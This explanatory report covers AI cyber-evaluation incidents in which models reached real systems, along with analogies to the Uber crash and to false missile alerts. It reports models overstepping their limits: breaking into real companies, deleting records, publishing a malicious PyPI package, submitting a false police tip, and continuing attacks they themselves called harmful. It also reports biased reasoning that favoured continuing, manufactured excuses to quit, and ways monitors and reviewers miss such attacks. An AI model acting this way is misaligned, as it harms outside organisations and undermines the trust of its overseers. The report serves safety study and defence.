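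The result also doesn't settle what drove Opus 4.6, a different model that already had a command for leaving and had tried to use it. The replays were also partly artificial, because another Claude model made up the tools' responses in multi-turn replays. Both cases suggest that a model that has lost its target will often take an exit if it has one. In both, people outside could come to harm only if the network was open.

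Evaluators have reason to hesitate over penalty-free exits because models may use them to avoid hard work. Anthropic found some of this in the training of Claude Mythos 5. Of the episodes a classifier flagged for biased reasoning, 18.6% involved a manufactured excuse to give up. The classifier flagged only about 2 to 3% of all episodes, so such excuses made up well under 1% of the total. Evaluators can require a justification for each exit, as Anthropic did, and check it. They can also report exits separately from failures, so that leaving a broken exercise does not lower a model's capability score.

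### Blocking an action and ending a run

A safeguard can stop one action and let the run continue, as Claude Code's auto mode does. This makes sense in daily use, where a single bad command should not end someone's session. The cyber classifiers in Anthropic's replay, by contrast, would have ended each session.

In that replay, auto mode denied 66% of actions for Claude Mythos 5, 55% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7% for the research model. Even for Mythos 5, about a third of the actions would have gone ahead. Anthropic therefore also relies on Claude Code prompting the user after three denials in a row, and thinks the models could hardly have carried out these attacks without the user knowing.

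How soon the question appears depends heavily on the denial rate. If every action had the same independent chance *p* of denial, the third consecutive denial would come after an average of (1 − *p*³) / ((1 − *p*)*p*³) actions. This gives about 7 actions for Mythos 5 and 11 for Opus 4.7, but about 3,100 for the research model, whose entire run contained roughly 1,330. Denials probably cluster, because a blocked model may try something similar, so the question would tend to appear sooner than the formula predicts. Even so, it might never have appeared for the research model. Anthropic acknowledges that such a low denial rate may not have reliably prevented harm.

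Someone also has to answer the question. The runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, and few evaluators watch a run for that long. If nobody answers, the agent waits, which is fairly safe as long as it has left nothing running in the background. A script that approves every request would be much worse, because it would give permission just after the classifier had flagged problems three times. A script that always refuses sends the agent back to try something else. Codex's instruction to stop and ask the user has the same weakness in an unattended test.

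Inspect, UK AISI's harness, instead ends the attempt if a bridged agent produces three consecutive responses that each contain a rejected call. Otherwise the model could keep proposing rejected calls indefinitely. Approvers can also end an attempt immediately by choosing "terminate" instead of "reject". But an oversensitive approver can ruin a long, expensive run. For an unattended test that is usually the better mistake, because the evaluator can repeat a lost run but may not be able to undo an action against a real system.

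Rejecting the agent's calls is not enough to end a run properly. Gertler and colleagues point out that approval rules and sandboxes fail independently. If the approval rules are too loose, an agent can do unauthorised damage inside an intact sandbox. Even the strictest approver cannot contain a process that has already escaped the sandbox.

### The disabled brakes in Tempe

In one vehicle-testing crash, investigators could time each step. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a public road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself with one operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the final seconds from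 the car's data.

Uber's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict her path. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

At that point the software held back the brakes for one second. Uber had designed this "action suppression" because it feared false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the pause began. When it ended, the braking the software was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. The design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe, so the car sounded an alert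 and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The Volvo had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which worked normally when a person was driving. Uber's setup turned both off whenever its own system took control. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brake unit had no way to prioritise if both systems sent it commands. These are real engineering problems, but the NTSB objected that Uber had removed a layer of protection without replacing all of its functions.

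Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. In 17 of them the car avoided her, because braking gave her time to move out of its path. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, and Volvo had an interest in a good result, so the true benefit may have been smaller. Even so, disabling the system probably did more harm than the one-second delay. Uber's software could increase braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have struck the woman at 32 to 35 miles per hour without the delay.

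The operator was Uber's remaining protection. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it gave both jobs to one person. It trained operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel. This operator looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and phone records show that a television programme was streaming throughout the trip. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact.

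Interference describes most of this. The factory braking was absent, Uber's own braking was suppressed for a second, and the emergency was left to a person who had not been alerted to it. Interference does not explain the earlier failure to recognise a pedestrian. For more than four seconds there was no safety action to suppress, so removing the delay would not have fixed that failure. Evaluators who look only for blocked actions can miss a safeguard that fails to detect when it is needed.

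The NTSB accepted that a brief suppression may be technically reasonable in an experimental system that is bound to raise false alarms. It criticized Uber for combining that delay with a rule against braking to soften a crash. By the time Uber resumed road tests in December 2018, it had solved the conflict between its software and Volvo's safety systems, so Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed active while Uber's software drove. Uber also allowed maximum braking to lessen an impact.

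### When a stub is legitimate

Uber also trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies in place of pedestrians. Delayed braking would have been acceptable there because nobody was in the car's path. Similarly, a stub in a software test is reasonable if no real person or system depends on the action it intercepts, and if a separate safeguard can still respond when something real goes wrong.

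Liu and colleagues use stand-ins in this way in a benchmark of 210 tasks in fields such as finance and healthcare. The agents work with mock services and never touch real user data. The harness logs every tool call and records the state of the environment before and after the run, through channels that the agents cannot alter. Evaluators can therefore see that an agent tried to raise an alarm, even though no real alarm went out, without relying on the agent's own account.

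A stub should also respond as the real destination would. Suppose a company's agent must ask a manager before making a large payment, and the manager refuses one request in five and often takes an hour to reply. If the test replaces the manager with a routine that immediately approves everything, it can show whether the agent asks, but not whether the agent would wait for a reply or what it would do after a refusal.

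Stop commands differ from other safety actions because they act on the harness, which is real even when the scenario is simulated. Sending one to a stub leaves a real program running and doesn't prevent any false alarms. The main reason to do so anyway is to study how models behave when they cannot leave. Such an experiment needs an environment with no connection to outside systems and a second stop command that the model cannot access and an operator has already tested.

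## How testers and operators misjudge whether a safety demand is live

A stub that intercepts alarms is harmless only while the alarms are simulated. The person who has to judge whether they are may have only a few minutes to decide, and the screen may look the same in an exercise as in an emergency.

### Four combinations

A safety demand is either live or simulated, and people can treat it as either. Two of the four combinations are errors.

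| | People treat it as live | People treat it as simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Live demand | The response limits the harm | The harm continues, and nobody is looking for it |
| Simulated demand | A needless response: a lost test run, or alarm among people outside the test | The exercise continues as planned |

Stopping a software test needlessly means little more than repeating the run, while missing a live safety demand can let harm to outsiders continue for months. Evaluators therefore have good reason to stop first and ask afterwards. A nuclear command post could not adopt the same rule, because responding to a false alarm might itself cause a disaster.

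The table sorts demands by how people treat them, which can differ from what they believe about them. An operator who doesn't know whether an alarm is real can still halt a run as a precaution.

### Missile alerts and a hijacking

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at other command posts, including the Pentagon's. *NORAD's Missile Warning System: What Went Wrong?* (US General Accounting Office, 1981) traced the false alarm to test data that had entered the live warning computers by mistake. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and dismissed the alarm within minutes, but fighter aircraft had already taken off.

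Nothing on NORAD's screens distinguished the test data from a real attack. The officers could correct the error because the test data had entered the system downstream of the sensors, so they could check the sensors independently. NORAD later built a separate facility for software testing so engineers no longer had to run test data on computers that might be needed for real warnings.

The false missile alert in Hawaii on 13 January 2018 began with an unannounced drill. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency started the drill during a change of shift, according to the Federal Communications Commission's 2018 report. The supervisor phoned the incoming officers, pretended to be from US Pacific Command, and played a recorded message. The message began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but in between it included the sentence "This is not a drill."

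The other officers on duty understood that it was a drill. The officer at the alert terminal later stated in writing that they had heard "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise", and had believed the threat was real. The commission could not interview this officer and did not vouch for the statement. The officer selected the live alert and confirmed it at a prompt that used the same wording for tests and real alerts. Phones across Hawaii then displayed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had not prepared a message for a false alarm.

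The state's investigation found that the same officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. The agency was also at fault, because it had written a drill script that contradicted itself and let one person send an alert to the whole state. A better-worded prompt might not have stopped an officer who sincerely believed a missile was coming, since that officer would have confirmed a live alert anyway. Requiring a second person's approval probably would have prevented the false alert, because the others in the room knew it was a drill.

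On 11 September 2001, military staff could have mistaken a real hijacking for an exercise. At about 8:38 a.m., Boston's air traffic control centre phoned the military's Northeast Air Defense Sector to report a hijacked aircraft and ask for fighters. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller replied that it was neither an exercise nor a test. The question was reasonable because NORAD had scheduled a large exercise simulating a bomber attack for that day.

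*The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) examined whether the exercise had slowed the military's response. NORAD's commander said that it took about 30 seconds to adjust to a real event. That was roughly a twentieth of the time between the call and the first plane's impact, but a small delay in exchange for certainty that the event was real. The commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because more staff than usual were on duty.

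Asking worked because the caller knew the answer. It works less well if the only people available to ask are mistaken or answer a slightly different question. OpenAI's staff answered a different question about their June alert when they established that the activity came from a test, since a test can still reach real systems.

### The open connection at Irregular

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which built hacking tests for Anthropic, knew that the tests were connected to the internet. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, and both companies believed this.

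Anthropic attributes the open connection to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies in some passages and to a "misconfiguration" in others. A misconfiguration occurs when someone sets up an agreed design incorrectly, so checking the setup against the design would reveal the error. In a misunderstanding, however, each company may have set up its own part as it intended, and each company's checks could pass.

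Irregular's post-mortem, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, also supports both readings. Irregular writes that internet access was available unintentionally, but argues that controlled access is sometimes critical for a realistic test. Its remedies include a clearer process for agreeing with customers on each test's setup and assumptions. One possible explanation is that some of Irregular's environments had internet access by design and Anthropic assumed its own did not. Neither company has published the specification they agreed on, so outsiders cannot confirm this.

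The prompt's false statement that there was no internet could mislead people as well as models. An evaluator reading a transcript would see that statement first, then see the model break into a computer, as expected in a hacking test. The evaluator could then mistake a successful attack on a stranger for a good test result.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Anthropic's July account describes the model extracting credentials and accessing the database, and its September assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and the package stayed up for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from the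 scanner to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application.

The fourth incident was the January run in which Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task. According to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, Irregular built all four evaluations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
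|---|---|
| January | Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's machine |
| From April | The other three incidents take place, over six runs |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts reviewing its transcripts, finds signs of internet access and stops all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the three affected organisations |
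| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident, which its first search had missed |
| September | Anthropic discloses the January incident, having notified everyone affected |

About six months passed between the January break-in and the shutdown of the tests. Another company's disclosure, rather than an alarm in either company's systems, prompted Anthropic's search. Once Anthropic looked, it took less than a day to stop the tests and four days to begin notifying those affected.

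None of the three victim organisations raised the alarm either. Anthropic had reached two of them by 30 July, and neither had detected the activity. PyPI's security systems did remove the malicious package automatically, so at least one outside safeguard treated the safety demand as live. But the removal did not lead Anthropic or Irregular to the open connection, and both remained unaware of it until the July review.

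Anthropic listed several measures that could have caught the problem, including checking every route to the internet before a test and monitoring the logs live. It also suggested that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had stated that they had internet access. An accurate prompt would also have helped the staff, who would have known to look for connections to outsiders.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. In September, after studying the models' reasoning more closely, it revised its view of the models' share of the blame and acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It still thinks the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

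### Irregular's explanation

Irregular's post-mortem, published in August, focuses on the case in which a fictional company's name matched a real domain. The evaluation tested whether a model could help a malicious employee reach sensitive data at a medium-sized company. The model received the target's name and the simulated company's internal addresses. In most runs it stayed inside the simulation, but in what Irregular calls "a handful" of cases, models targeted the real domain.

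Irregular gives a plausible reason for missing these cases. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and existing monitoring tools flag most of the legitimate attacks. The company also typically has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations. This mostly explains why bad runs are hard to find by reading logs, but not why nobody found the open connection, which someone could have tested before the first run.

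The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who found three incompatible explanations for the matching name in Irregular's post-mortem. Irregular blames human oversight, then says the real domain was too little known for its check to find, and finally warns that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward points out that repeating the check before each run would directly address only the last explanation. The post-mortem also gives no dates and no total number of incidents.

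The same article also makes a weaker objection, that Irregular may be contradicting itself by calling manual review insufficient while planning much more of it. Irregular's claim is that manual review is necessary but insufficient, which is consistent with planning more of it.

Irregular's statement that the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario" is harder to defend. Anthropic reports that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario, and only one involved a matching name. The open connection was common to all three. Treating them as one incident makes the matching name look like the main fault, but it would have been harmless in a sealed environment.

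### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

After Anthropic contacted Irregular, other developers learned that their models had also reached real systems during its tests.

| Developer | What its model reached | How the developer learned of it | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A real website whose domain matched the fictional target's name | Irregular notified it on 29 July | 4 August |
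| Meta | Another company's systems, through a security flaw | Irregular says it notified all relevant developers in late July | 5 August |
| Google | Three companies, in May, by guessing passwords or using credentials found online | Irregular notified it in late July | 18 September |

OpenAI (2026) describes the same combination as Anthropic: models were told they had no internet access when they did, and a fictional name matched a real one. The model also found and used credentials for the real site. An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies Meta's model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questions how the company authorises reduced safeguards during evaluations.

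The developers in these four cases were customers of one supplier, so a single fault affected all of them, and the cases are not independent discoveries of the same danger. None of the developers is known to have detected the fault before Anthropic's review. Using several testing firms would reduce this kind of shared failure, but it would also give more organisations access to models without safeguards.

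Google made its case public only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google's reasons were that the model had done no damage and had disconnected once it detected the mistake. Google compared the events to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company pays outsiders to find flaws in its systems. The comparison fails because a company that offers a bounty invites the search and sets its limits, and these three companies had not authorised anything. Stopping at that point was still better than continuing, and it limited the harm, but the model had already entered a protected system.

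Irregular wrote in its August post-mortem that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google, which it had notified in July, did not comment publicly until September. Readers in August could reasonably have concluded that the list of affected developers was complete.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has since cut off internet access for all the models it tests, until it has a new process for containing them. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says preventing such access is a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, is more sympathetic and suspects that the field needs new best practices. Mittelsteadt has the better argument about this incident, because the connection was open and closing it required no new technique. Fredrikson's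 point applies better to the Hugging Face case, where the models exploited a previously unknown flaw.

### A fictional company with a real name

Suppose a tester invents a company called Larkmoor Freight, gives it a simulated server, and tells a model to break in. But a real company with the same name has a website. If the model attacks that website, the model's log will show repeated attempts to get into Larkmoor Freight, which is what the tester expects to see.

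People normally check a target by its name. A reviewer who skims the log for unfamiliar companies will find none, and a monitor that checks targets against a list of permitted names may approve the attack. An engineer who responds to an alert and asks whether Larkmoor is the target will hear that it is. All of these checks wrongly assume that a matching name means the right target, so using them together adds little protection.

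Irregular's instructions contained the simulated company's internal network addresses, and the real company had a different address. A reviewer who compared addresses would have seen the attack leave the exercise, even though the name was correct. But addresses are harder to read than names, and a person under time pressure will tend to rely on the name.

The confusion can also affect companies other than the one whose name matches the target's. According to Rediff, Gemini guessed passwords at one company and, in later runs, searched the web for the target's name, found credentials in public repositories and used them to enter two more companies. Irregular describes a model that moved on to a site with a somewhat similar name. Checking only whether the exact name was free would have missed both cases.

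Testers could avoid the problem by giving fictional companies addresses that nobody can register on the public internet, such as those ending in ".test" or ".invalid", which internet standards reserve. But a model that sees such an ending has a strong hint that it is in a test and may behave differently. A tester who wants a convincing name therefore has to search for real uses of it before each run, and still needs a closed network in case the search misses one.

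### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Test material can also reach people who don't know a test is under way. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that Anthropic had asked the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected webpages.

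In the tip, the sender claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page described no suspect. The model left the optional name and contact fields blank. Anthropic reads the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, but the police could not have known that from the submission.

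The model's instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. The list covers common ways to cause harm on a shopping site or a social network, but it works badly for a police website, where an ordinary form can start an investigation. Because the test used randomly chosen pages, its designers could not have considered what each form would do, so a general ban on submissions would have been safer.

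For the police, the tip was a simulated demand in a live channel, much like the test data on NORAD's screens. The harmful error would have been to treat it as real and have investigators pursue an invented witness's account. The department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Officials have not explained why the system flagged it. If the reason was the vague wording or the missing contact details, a tip from a real witness who wanted to stay anonymous might also have been flagged and not forwarded.

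Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after it was made, and told the police on 7 October, nine days later. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* reports that the company had ended the automated test and added a validation step for future ones. The police called the delay unacceptable. By comparison, Anthropic began notifying the victims of the July incidents three days after identifying those incidents.

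Anthropic's report of 9 October describes related mistakes. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. In another test, Haiku 4.5 had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Willison (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website. All were incomplete, and the department did not process them.

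Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins, with minimal real-world impact. That seems right for the individual forms. But the tip was harmless because of the police's filter. Anthropic did not control that filter, and the police did not know that a test depended on it.

### How likely an alert is to be live

Most alerts during a hacking test are part of the exercise, so even a good warning sign of a real incident will usually be a false alarm. A worked example with invented numbers shows how often this happens.

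Suppose a test produces 1,000 alerts, of which one is live and 999 are simulated. A certain cue suggests that an alert is real, such as a company's name that appears in a public business register. The cue appears in 90% of live alerts and 5% of simulated ones. On average, 0.9 live alerts and about 50 simulated alerts will show the cue. The probability that an alert with the cue is live is therefore

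0.9 / (0.9 + 49.95) ≈ 1.8%.

Seeing the cue makes it about 18 times more likely than before that the demand is live, but an operator who sees it and assumes the demand is simulated will still be right more than 98% of the time. After a few weeks of this, the operator may well stop looking for the cue.

Whether to stop depends on the costs as well as the probability. Let *p* be the probability that the alert is live, *H* the harm that a stop would avoid if it is, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping pays on average if

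*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

With these numbers, stopping is worthwhile only if *H* is more than about 55 times *C*. If a needless stop wasted only one run, at $168 (the median price of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's practice network), the avoidable harm would have to exceed about $9,300. Staff time would raise that threshold, but a break-in at a real company could easily cost more. An operator who is almost sure that an alert is simulated can therefore still be right to stop.

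The calculation assumes that the operator knows how common live alerts are and how often the cue appears in each kind of alert. Nobody has good figures for AI evaluations, and a test with an undiscovered open connection will produce more live alerts than its operators expect. The calculation also assumes that the stop command works and prevents all of the harm in *H*, which the broken abort command in January would not have done. It assumes that stopping during a live event has no downside. It also includes only two choices for the operator, although a short pause to check may be much less disruptive than ending the run.

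Changing one number at a time shows what would help most.

| Situation | Chance that an alert with the cue is live | Harm must exceed the cost of a needless stop by |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1.8% | 55 times |
| Cue appears in every live alert | 2.0% | 50 times |
| Cue appears in only 0.5% of simulated alerts | 15% | 5.6 times |
| Only 1 alert in 10,000 is live | 0.18% | 556 times |
| Two independent cues, each as good as the original | 24% | 3.1 times |

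Making the cue rarer in simulated alerts helps a great deal, but making it more sensitive barely helps. The monitoring that Irregular describes is weak for this reason. If a tool flags 90% of live attacks and 90% of legitimate practice attacks, the probability that a flagged attack is live stays at 0.1%.

A second cue helps only if it is independent of the first, as the sensor data was for NORAD's officers. If an evaluator reads "no internet access" in the prompt and then finds the model describing its surroundings as simulated, that description is not independent evidence, because the model read the same prompt.

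The best cue that a safety demand is live is one that a simulated event cannot produce. In a test that is supposed to be sealed, no connection to a public address should succeed, whatever the model is doing and whatever its target is called, so one successful connection is enough to justify stopping the test.

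## How AI models judge whether their actions have real effects

When a supposedly sealed test has a connection to the internet, the model being tested is usually the first to find it. Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet at about the thirtieth of its nearly 1,900 actions, but Anthropic's staff learned of the connection only when they reviewed old transcripts in July. A model that recognised the real internet and stopped would be a valuable last safeguard, but it would have to interpret the evidence correctly and then act on it. Mythos 5 did not reliably do either.

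### Replaying an edited transcript

A transcript records a single run, so it cannot show whether a model attacked because it took its target for a simulation or would have attacked anyway. To find out, researchers cut the transcript off shortly before the attack, change one thing, and let the model continue. They run both the edited and unedited versions many times because the model's output varies. If the attack rates differ, the edit probably caused the difference.

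Researchers can edit the transcript by adding a line to a tool's output, a message from the user or a sentence in the model's own reasoning. They can also interrupt it to ask the model a question, such as whether the target is real.

Anthropic acknowledges several weaknesses in the method. A replay starts partway through a session, so the model inherits hours of its own earlier behaviour and may carry on the same way. The edits and invented tool responses do not perfectly match the original environment. Other models graded most of the outputs, and staff could not check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts differences between edited and unedited replays more than any single rate.

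### What Mythos 5 said and what it did

Mythos 5 planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI so that its fictional target would install it. It first recognised in its reasoning that doing this on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable, but in the same passage it concluded that the internet was probably simulated. According to Anthropic, one reason was that it did not recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the websites' identities, and another was that the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The date is weak evidence of a simulation, because a model's training data ends months before anyone uses it, so the correct date will often look like the future.

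Anthropic tested whether the model could have recognized from the tool outputs that it was acting on a real system. Researchers showed each output from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model's reasoning clearly interpreted only about 1% of the outputs that way. It treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address the question for the other 27%.

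This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The fresh copies were answering a direct question, and they had not read the prompt, which stated that there was no internet access. A careful reader who trusted the prompt would also have discounted some of the evidence.

The prompt stayed the same throughout the run, so it cannot explain why the model's answers changed. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility most often soon after it had settled on its plan, in about 88% of answers. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the package went online, even though the signs of a real internet had multiplied. The model also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described the answer as a private note that no operator would read, compared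 with 13% otherwise. Such unreliable reasoning can also mislead a monitor that reads it.

In one exchange, Mythos 5 estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When the researcher asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less. A 5% chance justifies stopping if the possible harm is more than 19 times as bad as stopping needlessly, which was very probably true here. The model replied that its next step, registering a throwaway account, was harmless in itself, but it was registering the account to publish the package.

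Stronger evidence that its target was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention that possibility but had little effect on its actions. In replays, researchers added signs of a production system, such as genuine certificate details, to a tool's output just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which it remarked that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of replays, roughly as often as it did without the added evidence.

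An unambiguous statement worked better. Researchers added a line identifying the machine as a live host on the public internet, not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, but in 22% of these replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

The researchers also tried adding a user message to remind the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when this reminder was the last thing it had read. The rate fell to 55% when one of the model's own turns followed the reminder, 45% with two turns and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. Anthropic found the same pattern in the other two incidents and suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model keeps doing something because it has already been doing it.

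The 40% figure is a poor guide to how fast a reminder wears off. The turns after the reminder seem to come from the original run, which had no reminder, so the edited transcript shows a model that has already ignored its instructions three times. In a live run, most copies would have stopped as soon as the reminder arrived. The figure does suggest that an instruction has less effect on a model that has already ignored it.

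### Claude Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Claude Opus 4.7 judged its situation more accurately but still attacked. After about 1,800 actions against its practice target, it found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. When researchers asked whether this was a real operating company, it said yes 89% of the time. However, 75% of the time it said it was authorised to access the system. It rated an arrangement between the company and the exercise's organisers as the most likely explanation.

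When researchers asked Opus 4.7 who had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's production system, it acknowledged every time that its actions were not permitted. Without such prompting, doubts about ownership or authorisation appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

Anthropic then varied the evidence about realism and about permission separately.

| What researchers added | Only read pages or data | Made changes, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Left the company alone |
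|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48% | 21% | 31% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | 50% | 17% | 33% |
| A banner on the company's system stating that access is not permitted | 21% | 2% | 77% |
| A message to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The registration record had almost no effect because Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real. The banner cut the more aggressive actions by about 90%. Evaluators cannot count on strangers to put up a banner, but they could have written its message themselves.

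The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the January incident resembled Opus 4.7 more than it resembled Mythos 5. It never described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated its targets as part of the exercise. It always claimed to be authorised. A check that only asked these models whether their targets were real would have missed their assumption that the targets belonged to the exercise.

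### The research model that stopped

Anthropic's internal research model made the most thorough attempt to determine whether its actions had real effects. After its practice target shut down, it used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether the internet it had reached was real. It found genuine security certificates, but one reply arrived in 0.155 seconds, which it considered too fast for a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. When Anthropic replayed this period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

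Fresh copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to the real internet, while the original had judged that only 31% did. This gap is much smaller than Mythos 5's, though Anthropic notes that part of the difference comes from looking only at the period when the research model was debating the question.

Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the most recent of the three models was the only one to stop when it recognised a real target. However, the stop looks like luck, because the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from the same point in the transcript.

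The attack might also have ended eventually in the other 94.5% of runs. If every ten further actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, half of the runs would stop within about 120 actions. But if the same reasoning leads the model to continue each time, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. Either way, a safeguard that might take another hundred actions to work offers little protection to a company whose systems the model has already entered.

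Evidence that the company was real affected the model's behavior, since the model never backed off when researchers used a fictitious name instead. It backed off every time when researchers wrote into its reasoning that the situation was real, but evaluators cannot do that in an ordinary test. Giving this model an approved exit, as Anthropic did in other replays, was a more practical way to get it to stop.

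### Saying that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

AISI used a similar method to investigate its own July incident, in which the open internet connection was deliberate. While trying to get malicious code into a real software project, Mythos 5 referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. A mistaken network configuration therefore cannot fully explain this kind of error.

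When a run grows too long for a model to process, the harness replaces the earlier turns with a summary, a step called compaction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, edited the summary that Mythos 5 would receive just before it submitted the code, adding up to 16 indications that the project's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the attack.

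With about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every sample. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and the model attacked in three of 25 samples. An attack rate of 12% after an explicit prohibition is high, even though some of the edits contradicted the rest of the summary and evaluators would normally put such an order in a prompt, where it might have more effect.

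Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they described the attack as harmful. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

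The researchers also examined the models' reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was not evidence either way. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that would let the task continue. Mythos 5 produced these arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause.

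Anthropic researchers separately replayed the same incident for *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

These results suggest that asking a model whether its actions have real effects is not a reliable safeguard. If an evaluator had paused Mythos 5 to ask, the model might well have answered correctly and then resumed the attack. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

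### Newer models in simulated replicas

Both organisations also built replicas, in which models start from or near the beginning of a similar task on a simulated internet. Replicas avoid the main weakness of replays, which is that a newer model has to continue from another model's misbehaviour.

| Model | Anthropic's replica: took a severely harmful action | AISI's 100 scenarios: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
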